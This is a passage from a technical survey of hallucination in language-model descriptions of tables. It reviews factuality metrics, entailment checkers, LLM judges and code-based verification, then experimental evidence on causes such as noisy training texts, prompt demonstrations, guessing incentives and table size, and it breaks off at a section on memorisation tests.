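To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues had crowdworkers choose the better of two texts 8,800 times. Across four very different systems, PARENT's correlation with the workers' preferences was 0.91 and BLEU's was 0.55. Across 13 versions of a single system, PARENT's correlation was 0.76 and ROUGE's was −0.59, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would tend to pick the worse versions. But for individual pairs of texts, PARENT's scores matched the workers' choices only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. PARENT is therefore useful for ranking systems but not for deciding whether a particular sentence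 is right.

One reason is that a statement can share words with the table but combine the facts wrongly. In the Lowland Cup table, a check based on shared words scores "Corrin Vale has 5 titles" as high as "Corrin Vale has 2 titles", because both numbers appear in the table.

PARENT also gives full credit to anything in the reference, even if the table doesn't support it, and this weakness matters more now than it did in 2019. Dhingra and colleagues justified giving this credit by noting that a system was unlikely to produce "Silkworm" if the word wasn't in the table. That was reasonable for systems trained on a few hundred thousand fact boxes, but a large language model may well have learned from the web that Silkworm was Dahlquist's band. PARENT would then reward it for a hallucination. PARENT can't be used on fresh tables in any case, because it needs a reference.

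### Entailment models

An entailment model is a classifier trained to judge whether a sentence follows from some input. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) used one trained on pairs of ordinary sentences. They turned each input fact into a simple sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub", then checked whether the generated text followed from the facts, to find hallucinations, and whether each fact followed from the text, to find omissions. "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area" fails both checks because it says children are welcome, which isn't in the data, and leaves out that Blue Spice is a pub.

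On one system's restaurant descriptions, this method agreed with expert annotators 97.8% of the time. Its mistakes included rejecting "cheap" for a restaurant with prices under £20. The inputs were easy, with only a few facts and nothing to count or compare. Statements about tables often require counting and comparing, so researchers have trained models specifically to check them. The two most common are TAPAS and TAPEX, which both learned to judge statements from the same dataset.

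*TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 118,275 statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables. Crowdworkers first wrote true statements, some about a single row and others that required counting or comparing several rows. Workers then rewrote true statements to make them false. They couldn't just insert "not" or "never", because a classifier could have learned to spot false statements from those words alone.

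TAPAS is a version of BERT, an older language model from Google, adapted to tables. The model receives each word along with its row and column and, if the word is a number, its rank within the column. *TAPAS* (2020) showed that the row and column information and the pretraining on tables contributed most to the model's accuracy.

Eisenschlos, Krichene and Müller (2020), in *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training*, turned TAPAS into an entailment model that outputs the probability that a table supports a sentence. Before training it on TabFact, they trained it on millions of artificial statements about tables from a December 2019 copy of Wikipedia. They made some by swapping names in real sentences, so that "Greg Norman has the highest earnings" became "Steve Elkington has the highest earnings", and generated others from a small grammar, such as "The sum of Earnings when Country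 is Australia is 2,909,311".

In *TAPEX*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to imitate a program that runs database queries. For example, given the Lowland Cup table and a query for the number of clubs with at least one title, the model should output 3. It generates the answer as text without running the query, so it can still be wrong.

To use either model as a metric, researchers give it each generated sentence together with the table and report the percentage of sentences it accepts. How much that percentage means depends on how often the model is right:

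| Judge | Accuracy on TabFact |
|---|---|
| BERT without access to the table | 50.5% |
| TAPAS, all statements | 81.0% |
| TAPAS, single-row statements | 92.3% |
| TAPAS, multi-row statements | 75.6% |
| TAPEX, all statements | 84.2% |
| People, on a smaller subset | 92.1% |

TAPAS scores 83.9% on the subset that people judged. The first row is reassuring because it shows that the wording alone reveals almost nothing about whether a statement is true. But some of the correct answers are luck. When Eisenschlos and colleagues trained a smaller version of TAPAS nine times, only 55.5% of the statements got a correct answer from all nine copies.

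An imperfect checker lowers the scores of good models and makes the differences between models look smaller. Suppose that a share *a* of a model's sentences are true, and that the checker is right with probability *q* about true and false sentences alike. The checker will then accept

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

of them. With *q* = 0.84, a model that never makes a mistake scores 84%. A model with 90% true sentences scores 77%, and one with 80% scores 70%. In practice, *q* depends on the kind of sentence. In the FreshTab experiments, TAPEX accepted up to 88% of a model's statements when models could choose what kind to write, presumably because they chose easy ones.

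Negative statements have particularly low acceptance rates. For the most varied set of fresh tables, TAPEX accepted between 48% and 63% of them, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 80% to 92% of superlatives. These figures don't show whether the models wrote false statements or TAPEX misclassified true ones, but there is some reason to suspect misclassification. Negative statements make up only about 3% of TabFact's validation set, so TAPEX had few to train on. When Onderková and colleagues read its classifications, they also noticed that it did better on simple statements than on complex ones.

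TAPAS and TAPEX also cannot label a statement as neither supported nor refuted by a table. Chen and colleagues dropped the "neutral" label from TabFact because annotators kept confusing it with "refuted". A checker trained on this data has to label "Railway workers founded Aldermouth" as supported or refuted, although the cup table does neither. A 2021 competition included neutral statements, and Müller (2021), in *TAPAS at SemEval-2021 Task 9*, had to train a second model on artificial examples to find them. Long tables are another problem because TAPAS can read only a limited amount of text and shortens cell contents to make a table fit.

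The age of the data affects the checkers too. LogicNLG comes from the multi-row half of TabFact, and both have 7,392 tables. Depending on how the data was split, TAPAS and TAPEX may have trained on some of the tables and sentences that researchers now use to test language models. The copy of Wikipedia used for TAPAS's artificial statements probably contains many of those tables. Neither checker was trained on tables from 2025. If a language model scores lower on new tables, either the model or the checker may be less accurate on them.

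Models sometimes produce no usable sentence, for instance when a long chain of reasoning doesn't reach an answer. Onderková and colleagues note that TAPEX counts these empty outputs as wrong, while TAPAS counts them as correct. In one of their experiments, 11% of the outputs of Magistral, a reasoning model, were empty, and it scored 83.0% with TAPAS and 79.2% with TAPEX. Excluding the empty outputs would reverse the order, with TAPAS accepting about 81% of the sentences and TAPEX about 89%.

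### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives the table, the text and a set of instructions, much as a human annotator does. For FreshTab, Onderková and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B almost the same instructions as their annotators. Its verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.53, compared with 0.12 for TAPAS and 0.11 for TAPEX. An LLM judge can also apply labels such as "not checkable" and read other languages. FreshTab used Llama for German, French and Russian tables, which TAPAS and TAPEX can't handle directly.

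The main difficulty is that judges differ in strictness. GPT-4 found errors in far more of GPT-3.5's phone descriptions than people did, but in GEM 2024, a competition in generating text from data, LLM judges gave higher scores than people. Error rates from different LLM judges therefore can't be compared with each other or with rates from human annotators.

Judges may also favour their own text. This was a risk for FreshTab because its judge, Llama 3.3, was also one of the models being tested. Onderková and colleagues describe Llama as free of bias towards its own output, although one of the other models they tried as judges agreed better with the human annotators. That result applies to one judge on one set of tables, so other studies need to repeat the check.

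A judge model, like the model being tested, can draw on facts memorized in training. If its training data included Brackwater's six titles, it might accept a sentence that gives that number even though the table lists four. It might also reject a correct description of a counterfactual table because the description conflicts with memorized facts. Tables newer than both models' training data reduce this risk. They don't help if both models misread a table in the same way, for example by treating a "total" row as a country.

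Judges may be more useful for distinctions that people find hard. Calò also had language models apply the logic-based scheme that human annotators had struggled with. This work also appeared as a 2026 paper with Mahamood, Gatt and van Deemter. The models showed potential, and using them would make it possible to annotate far more text. If people often get these categories wrong, agreement with people isn't a good test of a judge, so researchers need to test judges on examples whose correct label follows from the logic.

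### Running a statement as code

Programs are much more reliable than language models at counting and comparing, so another approach is to translate a sentence into code and run it on the table. Chen and colleagues tried this for TabFact. Their system combined about 50 functions, such as *count* and *average*, into possible programs and chose the one that seemed to fit the sentence best. It was right about 65% of the time, no better than a text classifier from the same year. Many programs return an answer without expressing what the sentence means, and the system often couldn't distinguish them from programs that do.

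Today's language models can write the code directly. Eida and colleagues used this for STAT-TO-TEXT, their September 2026 study of statements with words such as *all*, *some*, *no* and *most*. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 invents 100 tables, each with 15 rows and between 5 and 10 columns.
2. A model writes 20 statements about each table.
3. The same model writes a Python function to check each statement. It sees the column names but not the cells, so it can't tailor the code to particular values.
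4. A computer runs the functions on the table and records whether each statement is true.

One of the tables lists 15 patients, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote that most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200 mg/dL. The set R contains the patients older than 60, and S contains those with cholesterol above 200:

| Patient in R | Age | Cholesterol | In S? |
|---|---|---|---|
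| PT001002 | 62 | 223 | yes |
| PT001003 | 68 | 198 | no |
| PT001005 | 76 | 245 | yes |
| PT001007 | 76 | 179 | no |
| PT001009 | 69 | 178 | no |
| PT001013 | 73 | 233 | yes |

"Most" requires |R ∩ S| > ½|R|. Here both sides equal 3, so the statement is false. The model's own code gave the same result.

Eida and colleagues tested four open models. They also judged the statements for 30 tables per model themselves, 2,400 statements in all, to see how reliable the code was. The last three columns below refer to this sample:

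| Model | Uses only things in the table | True according to the code | Sample: true according to the code | Sample: true according to people | Sample: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 48.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.0% | 87.3% | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.5% | 93.8% | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

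Nearly all the statements mention only columns, names and values from the table, even when half the statements are false. A metric that checks for words or numbers that are not in the table, as PARENT does, would therefore miss most of these errors.

The patients, shops and farms in the tables don't exist, so the models can't have learned about them in training, and the errors must come mainly from misreading the table or from faulty logic. General expectations could still play some part. For example, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that all patients aged 70 or older had cholesterol above 230, which sounds plausible for elderly patients, but one of the three had 179.

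The code and the human annotators agreed on 91.2% of the statements. Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that the code marked as false, so the accuracy figures are probably too low. This affects the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, most, because it wrote the worst code as well as the worst statements. The annotators judged 56% of its sampled statements true, almost ten percentage points more than its code marked as true. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 48 points to 40.

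Some of Llama 3.1 8B's code contained surprisingly basic errors. It rejected the statement that most employees had a performance rating of at least 4.0 because one employee had a rating of 3.8, as if "most" meant "all". When checking the statement that at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertiliser, it found a farm that used 611 kg and listed it as a violation. In at least eight cases, the code reported no violations but still returned "false".

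A false statement can also pass when the same model writes both the statement and the check, because the model may misunderstand a phrase the same way both times. The human check found only 39 false statements that the code had accepted, so this was rare here. Having one strong model write all the checks would be a simple improvement, and would also make the scores of different models easier to compare.

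Even perfect code only determines whether a statement is true, not whether it is misleading. GPT-OSS-120B wrote that all patients with a diastolic blood pressure of 70 have arthritis. This is correct, but there is only one such patient, so a human annotator might well call the sentence misleading. A statement about all members of an empty group is also true by definition, so "all patients over 90 are smokers" would pass if the table had no patients over 90.

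The study excluded a table when a model got stuck or its code failed to run, which left only 78 of the 100 tables for GPT-OSS-20B. If the excluded tables were harder, that model's score is too high. Eida and colleagues also didn't report how well the human annotators agreed with each other. Real tables are often longer and messier than the study's 15 tidy rows, with merged cells, footnotes and missing units.

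### Finding unstated assumptions

A statement about a messy table may depend on an assumption that isn't in the table, and better code can't solve this problem. Onderková and Dušek propose a logic programming method meant to find these assumptions. They store the table as a list of facts in the language Prolog and have a language model (Qwen 3.5 35B) translate each statement into a query. For example, "Tuesday is colder than Monday" becomes a query that looks up the two temperatures and compares them.

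If the query fails, the model first looks for different names for the same thing, such as "mon" for Monday, and corrects errors in the code. If the query still fails, the model generates an assumption that would make the statement true, and Prolog retests the statement with that assumption. For instance, 20 degrees is warmer than 60 if the first temperature is in Celsius and the second in Fahrenheit.

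Nearly all of the human-written sentences in LogicNLG should be correct, but the method confirmed only about 65% of them at first and about 80% once it could match different names. Half of the suspicious cases that Onderková and Dušek checked by hand came from bad translations into Prolog, so a failed query is a reason to recheck a sentence, but not evidence of a hallucination.

The assumptions that really were missing could also confuse a human annotator. In one case, the reader had to know that years BCE count backwards, and in another that the last row was a total. Onderková and Dušek want to build a metric that counts how many such assumptions a statement needs, instead of labelling it true or false.

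The method is weakest so far at suggesting the right assumptions. For the statement that only one of the artists in a table is named after a state, the model suggested the assumption that Texas is a state. This is necessary but not sufficient, because the statement also depends on none of the other artists having a state's name. Onderková and Dušek have not yet compared the method's verdicts with human judgments, but they plan to do so using the annotated statements from FreshTab.

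## Studies of causes, from training texts to table reading

To find the cause of an error, researchers have to change one thing, such as the training texts or the size of the table, and keep everything else the same. They have run many such experiments on some suspected causes and hardly any on others. Much of the work predates large language models, so the results may not apply to a model that gets only a table and an instruction.

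### Training texts that say more than their tables

Developers used to train neural networks to describe tables on thousands of tables, each paired with a text. The easiest way to get such pairs was to use existing texts. WikiBio pairs 728,321 Wikipedia fact boxes with the first sentence of the article, and RotoWire pairs basketball statistics with reports by sports journalists. But the Wikipedia editors and the journalists included facts that aren't in the tables. A network trained on their texts learns to add such details too, and makes them up when the input doesn't supply them.

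In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2020) could trace only about 60% of the content of the RotoWire reports to the statistics. In a sample of 30 reports, 44% of the unsupported sentences were about earlier games or career records, and 21% were about the schedule. Ji and colleagues use the remark that Houston had won six of its last seven games as an example of an extrinsic hallucination, but it comes from one of the journalists' reports.

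Wang removed the unsupported content from the training reports and retrained three existing networks with the same settings as before. An automatic check extracted facts such as "Dwight Howard, 26, points" from the new reports and looked them up in the statistics. The share of correct facts rose from 74.8% to 79.9% for one network and from 87.5% to 91.5% for another. The third was already above 90%, and its reports became almost identical to one another. The check shows that the networks copied numbers more accurately, but it skips anything that isn't a statistic, such as an invented knee injury, so it can't show whether unsupported additions became rarer. Wang's explanation for the improvement is that unsupported numbers in the training reports make it harder to learn when and where to copy from the table.

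In *Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality*, Thomson, Zhao and Sripada (2020) added missing data and left the reports unchanged. RotoWire reports often open by stating who beat whom on which day, but the statistics don't include the day. A network trained on hundreds of these openings writes phrases like "on Wednesday" without any data to support them. The researchers added the day, the stadium and each team's next game, and extended the automatic check to cover them. Over ten training runs with each version of the data, the average share of correct facts rose from about 70% to 76%. The journalists' own reports scored 92%, so the check is not perfect.

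In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), a program labelled each word in WikiBio's training sentences as supported or unsupported. The paper compares a standard network with an identical one trained without the unsupported words. Removing them reduced the share of unsupported words in the output from 4.20% to 0.74%. It also made the output sentences shorter and sometimes nearly empty, such as "wayne r. dynes is a professor", for a man whose fact box also lists his date of birth and two other occupations.

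These percentages come from the same labelling program that cleaned the training data. It finds only about 60% of the unsupported words, so human ratings are more convincing. In a second experiment, on unrevised Wikipedia sentences collected for ToTTo, people judged 21% of the standard network's outputs fully factual, compared with 50% after cleaning. However, the share of fully fluent outputs fell from 26% to 9%. These figures are rough, since the percentages suggest a sample of about 34 texts per network.

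The WikiBio results also show that choosing a network by its BLEU score can favor one that hallucinates more. The network with the highest BLEU had the highest share of unsupported words, 10.1%. In the references, 23.8% of words were unsupported, so a network that imitates them closely will learn to add unsupported words too.

Removing text also shrinks the training set, which could itself affect the results. To control for this, *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View* (2021) ranks training examples by the number of unsupported names relative to the length of the text, then compares the cleanest examples with random subsets of the same size. Networks trained on the cleanest examples did better.

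### When the training texts leave things out

Mismatched training pairs don't always lead to additions. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, studied restaurant descriptions that crowdworkers had written from short records. The workers often skipped an attribute, and sometimes added or changed one. Dušek and colleagues kept the sentences and corrected the records to match them, which a program can do automatically. They measured errors as

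(added + missing + wrong attributes) ÷ attributes in the record

and trained the same network on four versions of the data:

| Training data | Error rate | With reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Only additions corrected | 13.09% | 3.09% |
| Only omissions corrected | 2.61% | 0.53% |
| Everything corrected | 0.97% | 0.12% |

Almost all of the errors were omissions. With the original data and no reranking, missing attributes accounted for 15.77 of the 15.94 percentage points of error, and added ones for 0.06. Correcting the additions alone therefore had little effect. These results are strong evidence that mismatched pairs cause errors, but they provide little evidence about hallucination, because this network hardly ever hallucinated.

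### ToTTo's revised sentences

Because WikiBio and RotoWire contain so many unsupported statements, it is hard to tell whether a network hallucinates because of its training data or because of its own limitations. Parikh and Wang built ToTTo to separate the two. A program first found Wikipedia sentences that seemed to match a table, for example because they shared a number with it or mentioned three cells from the same row. Annotators then revised each sentence in steps:

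1. They highlighted the cells that supported the sentence, and dropped the example if there were none.
2. They deleted every phrase that the table, its title or its headings didn't support.
3. They replaced an unclear pronoun with a name.
4. A second group of annotators corrected the grammar.

One original sentence says that the German sprinter Gabriele Becker won a national under-23 title and was then selected for the 1995 World Championships. The table lists only international competitions, so the final version says only that Becker competed at the championships, individually and in the relay. The deletions shortened sentences from an average of 26.6 tokens to 15.9.

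The highlighted cells also specify what the network should write about. Without them, a network has to predict which of perhaps a hundred cells the reference mentions, and a faithful sentence about different cells would get a low score.

Human judges found 93.6% of the reference sentences faithful, but only 76.2% of the best network's outputs. In one unfaithful output, Western Province won a 1939 rugby match 17–6, when the team had lost by that score. Errors in the training texts therefore leave much of the hallucination unexplained.

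Parikh and Wang also compared two versions of this network, one given general training on books alone and the other on books and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia text included the original versions of the test sentences, before they were revised. On tables unlike those in ToTTo's training set, 66.6% of the Wikipedia version's outputs were faithful, compared with 74.2% for the books version. Earlier exposure to the sentences had no visible benefit and may even have made the network more likely to add unsupported information.

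### Corrections during generation

Developers can also reduce errors while the network generates text, without cleaning the training data. In the restaurant study, the network produced several candidate sentences, a classifier estimated which attributes each one expressed, and the system picked the candidate that best matched the record. This reranking cut the error rate from 15.94% to 4.27%, though cleaning the data cut it further.

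The WikiBio study splits the text-generating part of the network into three branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. During training, the content branch is active for supported words, the hallucination branch for unsupported ones, and the fluency branch for both. A user can turn down the hallucination branch when generating text. With weights of 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency, unsupported words fell from 4.20% to 1.43%, and the sentences were slightly longer than the standard network's. Human judges rated 76.6% of these sentences factual, compared with 86.1% for the network trained on cleaned text, but found the three-branch network's sentences more fluent and complete.

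Branches of this kind have to be part of the network from the start. Reranking works with almost any language model because it needs only several outputs and a way to check them. Its success depends on the checker, and checking a sentence about a large table is much harder than matching eight restaurant attributes.

### Models that get only a prompt

Kasner and Dušek didn't train the four language models in their study to describe tables, but the models also added details to short records. Training on WikiBio or RotoWire doesn't obviously explain these additions, although developers rarely publish a full list of the datasets they use.

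General training data may have a similar effect. Wikipedia pages show a fact box next to an opening sentence that includes facts missing from the box, and news sites print match reports next to the statistics. A large model has probably processed millions of such pages. The effect is plausible but untested, since a direct test would require removing these pages and retraining a large model.

The effect of missing input is much easier to test in a prompted model, because the experimenter only has to add or remove a field. ToTTo gives an example from a trained network, using a table of a film actor's roles in which the actor's name appears only in the page title. The network correctly wrote that Pillarella played Tommy in *Pizza Bagel* when it was given the title, but gave the role to "Harris" when it wasn't. A sentence about a film role normally names an actor, so the network supplied one.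 In Kasner and Dušek's early trials, models also supplied units that were missing from the data. The practical remedy is to include the title, units and date in the prompt.

### Imitating the examples in a prompt

A prompt can include demonstrations, which are tables with finished descriptions for the model to imitate. They usually make the output more like the reference texts, but they may also make the model more likely to add details that aren't in the table.

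*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* tests this on 500 ToTTo examples with zero, one, three, five or ten demonstrations. The main text describes the demonstrations as random, but according to the appendix a program chose the most similar tables from 5,000 training examples. An entailment model then estimated the probability that each description followed from the highlighted cells. The results for LLaDA, the diffusion model that did best in the human annotation, were:

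| Demonstrations | BLEU | Average entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 |

A single demonstration produced nearly all of the gain in BLEU and more than half of the fall in entailment. Entailment also fell with the first demonstration for the other models in the study, including GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Extra training on ToTTo had a similar effect on LLaDA, raising the best BLEU score to 24.2, but average entailment in that setting was only 0.36.

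The published examples suggest a reason. One input contains only a year, the film title *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn, while the reference names the actress, Alma Jodorowsky. LLaDA gave the role to Maisie Williams, and the version with extra training gave it to Colin Hanks. In ToTTo the name would normally come from the page title, but this input doesn't include it. Without the title, a carefully revised reference again contains information missing from its input. If the demonstrations have the same gap, the model learns from them to supply names that aren't in the input. The study doesn't test this explanation, but restoring the titles would be an easy way to do so.

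The 30 outputs per model that people labelled all came from prompts with three demonstrations. The full breakdown by error type is:

| Model | Faithful | Wrong name | Off topic | Other unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-Neo | 0% | 14% | 30% | 20% |
| LLaDA | 47% | 23% | 10% | 40% |
| LLaDA with extra training | 27% | 40% | 10% | 37% |

LLaDA's figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because one output can have several errors. GPT-Neo's add up to 64%, which leaves over a third of its outputs unexplained. With so few outputs, only large differences are meaningful, such as LLaDA's lead over the two older models.

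The annotators didn't label any outputs written without demonstrations, so nobody has confirmed by hand that demonstrations make LLaDA less faithful. Without examples to follow, a model may just restate the cells, which an entailment model will readily classify as faithful, so part of the fall in measured faithfulness may reflect a change in style. The largest model tested also has only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might follow an instruction to use only the input even when the examples don't. Until someone tests this, it makes sense to use demonstrations whose descriptions contain nothing beyond their own inputs.

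### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucination results from how developers train and score models. Their argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge collection of text. Some facts follow no pattern. A stranger's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from anything else, and it may appear just once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues show that a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More generally, they relate writing to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid:

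rate of errors in writing ≳ 2 × rate of errors in judging validity

The bound assumes that there are many more possible errors than valid answers, and that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training data.

The second stage is meant to make the model more useful and truthful, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only help. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer is correct with probability *p* can then expect

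*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should admit that it doesn't know.

The argument about birthdays mostly doesn't apply when the answer is in the prompt. If the table gives the number of titles Aldermouth has won, a model doesn't need to have learned it. The general relation between writing and judging statements still applies, because the proof covers prompts of any kind. It implies that a model that often misjudges statements about a large table should also write false ones, but it doesn't explain why the model misjudges them.

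Kalai and colleagues illustrate this kind of error by asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer, 1, can be read from the question. They attribute the error to the model's limited ability rather than a missing fact, since models process text in chunks and not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted correctly. They also warn that letting a model search for information may not help with such mistakes.

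The incentive to guess matters most when the table has a gap. If training has rewarded complete, confident answers, a model may well name an actor who isn't in the input. But a model describing a table, unlike one answering an exam question, can leave out anything doubtful and write about something else. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on whether the scoring also rewards coverage, as PARENT does. Kalai and colleagues present a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks, but they don't test whether different scoring would change how models describe tables.

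### Reading a table as a string

Turning a table into a string keeps each row together but puts the values in a column a whole row apart. The start of the Lowland Cup table, without its headings, might read "Aldermouth, 5, 2019, 21000, Brackwater, 4, 2023, 14500". To add up the titles, a model has to pick out every fourth value, starting with the second. In a table with 30 columns, it has to pick out every 30th value, and a slip of one position gives a value from the wrong column.

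Column order affects how well models handle tables, even though it doesn't change what most tables mean. In a test from *MMTU* (2025), a large collection of table tasks, shuffling rows, columns or both lowered scores, and shuffling columns lowered them more than shuffling rows. In another test, leading models of the time found a fact hidden in long ordinary text almost every time, but did much worse when it was hidden in a table. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports losses of up to 20% after changes to the order of the input or the removal of markers between its parts.

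The choice of file format seems to matter less. In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) tested five language models on tables in six formats. Some tables had merged cells, such as a "Revenue" heading that spans the columns for two quarters. HTML can record which columns such a heading covers, but CSV and ordinary Markdown can't. Even so, overall accuracy was 81.2% with HTML and 80.8% with CSV.

This near tie may be partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if two small models both gave the expected answer, which probably removed many questions where merged headings cause confusion. Accuracy was lower on HiTab, a set of real tables with several levels of headings.

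Other results depend on the model and the task. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test with telecommunications tables, HTML worked best for most models, but Llama models did slightly better with Markdown. Markdown also used 42% fewer tokens. Images of tables did considerably worse than text. One model that accepts both scored 77.2% with images and 85.6% with text. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found JSON helpful for looking up single values but worse for calculations that run through several rows in order. A plausible reason is that JSON usually repeats the column name next to every value, which makes each value easy to identify but the table longer.

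Table size has a larger and more consistent effect. In *RUST-BENCH* (2025), the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B fell steadily as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, even though these sizes are within the models' limits. The long and short tables were different tables, so the long ones may have been harder in other ways. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) avoids this problem by cutting tables down to several sizes. Accuracy on column averages declined gradually with size, and accuracy on subtraction dropped sharply beyond 4,000 tokens, except for GPT-4o-mini.

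All of these models are well behind current ones, which can probably handle longer tables before their accuracy falls. The tests also use questions with fixed answers. A model describing a table can choose easier facts, so its error rate may rise more slowly as the table grows.

One possible remedy is to give the model only the part of the table it needs. In ToTTo, the best network's BLEU score was 43.9 when it received only the highlighted cells with their headings, and 26.8 when it received the whole table with the same cells marked. But someone has to choose the cells, and a claim such as "the largest ground" can't be checked without the rest of the column.

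Some systems let the model filter and sort the table step by step without reading all of it. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) compares two of them, Chain-of-Table and Tree-of-Table. As tables grew, Chain-of-Table became more accurate and Tree-of-Table became less accurate. Both had the same restricted view of the table, so size alone can't explain the difference.

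### Calculating over many cells

A model can find every cell it needs and still miscalculate. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, models did much better at lookups and counts than at subtraction and correlation. A computer adds 10,000 values as reliably as ten, so calculation errors should disappear if the model writes a program and a computer runs it.

*Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) compares direct reading with systems that translate a question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Direct reading worked reasonably well on short tables but much less well on long ones. The SQL systems handled long tables better, provided the tables had a regular structure. On less regular tables their accuracy fell sharply, because a query can't easily add up a column when some cells contain phrases instead of numbers. Systems that combine both methods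 scored in between. One of these, Weaver, correctly answered 57.2% of questions about short irregular tables and 35.4% of questions about long ones.

Newer models still write many wrong queries. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 100 questions about a retail database. The models had the table and column names and one attempt at each query. They answered between 45.5% and 50.5% of the questions correctly. With a short document explaining what the data meant, they answered between 67.7% and 68.7% correctly.

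The document explained what the column names leave unclear, such as whether "region" means the customer's or the shop's, and whether cancelled orders count as revenue. It also explained that inventory figures are daily snapshots, so adding them up over a month gives a meaningless total. Rumiantsau and Fokeev call such results silent hallucinations, because the query runs without an error message and the user sees only a number.

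Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, a company that makes software for defining business terms in this way, so they have an interest in the result, but they published their code and data. They didn't test the models reading the data directly, so their figures show which errors remain with SQL but not how many errors SQL prevents.

Some systems block any word that would make a model's query invalid. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite one that eliminates 96% of syntax errors, but a valid query can still use the wrong column. They also cite a comparison by dbt Labs, another software company. When systems with built-in definitions failed, they usually refused to answer, while those without them confidently gave wrong numbers. In a written description, a refusal does much less harm than a wrong number, since the writer can leave the sentence out.

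Code seems most useful for tidy tables with clear headings, like those in Eida and colleagues' study, where the strongest model wrote reliable code to check its own statements. A system could also use code before the description is written, to calculate the totals and rankings, so that the model only has to put them into words. Comparing these descriptions with ones written from the raw table would show how many errors this prevents.

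### Ranking the causes

In order of experimental support, the five causes are:

| Cause | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training texts that don't match their tables | Retraining on cleaned data reduced errors in several datasets, and human ratings agree | Older networks trained for the task |
| 2. Large tables and the order of their columns | Accuracy fell when experimenters enlarged or shuffled tables | Questions with fixed answers, mostly older models |
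| 3. Calculation over many cells | Calculations were harder than lookups, and SQL coped better with long, regular tables | Little direct evidence on written descriptions |
| 4. Imitation of demonstrations | Entailment fell for every model in one study | Small models, no human check of the fall |
| 5. Rewards for guessing | A mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks | No experiment with tables |

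Table size and calculation would move to the top of the ranking for a current model that gets only a prompt, because the experiments on them use prompted language models, while the retraining experiments use outdated networks. The ranking leaves out memory that overrides the table, because none of these experiments test what happens when the two conflict.

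## Tests of whether models have memorised tables

A model may have stored three different things that could help it describe a table:

- the table itself, with its cells in their original order
- the benchmark's reference sentences
- facts about the people and events in the table, which it could have learned from any text

A model can have one of these without the others. For example, it might know from a newspaper that Aldermouth won the Lowland Cup in 2019 without being able to write out any row of the table.

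The tables in the standard benchmarks LogicNLG and ToTTo come from Wikipedia, so a model trained on Wikipedia has probably processed many of them, even if its developers removed every benchmark file. Crowdworkers wrote the sentences in LogicNLG, so a model can only have learned those from the benchmark or a copy of it. The sentences in ToTTo are revised versions of sentences from Wikipedia, so a model could have learned the originals from Wikipedia but the revisions only from the benchmark or a copy.

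No practical test covers all three:

| Test | Table | Reference sentences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing rows or cells | yes, if stored word for word | no | no |
| Multiple-choice questions about rows | partly, mixed with general knowledge | no | partly |
| Published order against shuffled order | only as part of the benchmark file | only as part of the benchmark file | no |
| Probabilities with and without another example | familiarity with the dataset as a whole | familiarity with the dataset as a whole | no |
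| Searching the training data | yes | yes | yes, if the tester knows what to look for |

The last test looks like the best one, but it works only when developers publish their training data.

### Completing known datasets

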